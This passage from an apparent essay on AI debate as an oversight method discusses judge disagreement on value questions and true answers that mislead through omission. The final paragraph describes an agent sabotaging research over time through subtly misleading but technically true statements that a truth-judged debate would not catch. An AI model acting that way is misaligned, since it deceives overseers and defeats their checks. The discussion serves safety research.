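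People who think an answer's quality is independent of judges must explain how anyone could find out what that quality is. When two careful people have heard every argument and still disagree, no experiment will show which of them is right. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a perfect judge called Hercules. Frazier and Cox (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws* how real judges can struggle to explain their decisions when they are uncertain what they ought to do. Learning more facts may not remove that uncertainty.

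For training an oracle, the two views differ less than they seem to, because developers can only collect verdicts from real judges. If two ideal judges would disagree about the bus plan, the first view implies that there is no single right answer, so the oracle should report both conclusions and the values behind them. On the second view, one judge may be mistaken, but an oracle trained on verdicts has no way to determine which, so honesty again requires reporting both. A debate that must have a winner discourages this, because it rewards each debater for appealing to the judge's values. Such a debate could still help with the factual parts of the question, such as how many passengers would lose their service.

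Evidence from other subjects is of limited help. Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters on mathematics because its answers can be checked, and they only hope that the method will extend to what they call "fuzzy tasks". A judge might excel at spotting false steps in a proof but have no special ability to weigh a district's bus service against everyone else's time.

### True answers that leave something out

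Even when a question has a definite answer, a true reply can mislead the reader or omit something useful. Suppose that 12 of 20 trials found that a drug helps and 8 found no benefit. If an oracle's answer accurately describes the 12 and omits the other 8, it contains nothing false, but the reader will be too confident in the drug. Or if a researcher asks which of two experiments to run, the oracle might correctly name the better one without mentioning a cheaper third experiment that would completely answer the research question.

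An opposing debater could point out either omission, but doing so doesn't help it win when the judge decides only whether the statements are true. The original debate design rewarded the most true and useful statements, which gives debaters a reason to mention the missing trials. UK AISI's extra check on research papers similarly tests whether a paper is informative about the original question. Both remedies require the judge to decide what is useful, so they depend more on approval than a check for truth does.

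Small omissions can also add up. UK AISI warns that an agent could sabotage research over a long period through statements that are subtly misleading but not technically false, so a debate about truth would not catch them. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, find more generally that a correct verdict does not determine what else the transcript of a debate conveys. UK AISI lists as an open problem how far honest answers would lead to good actions when the same model also carries out the research.
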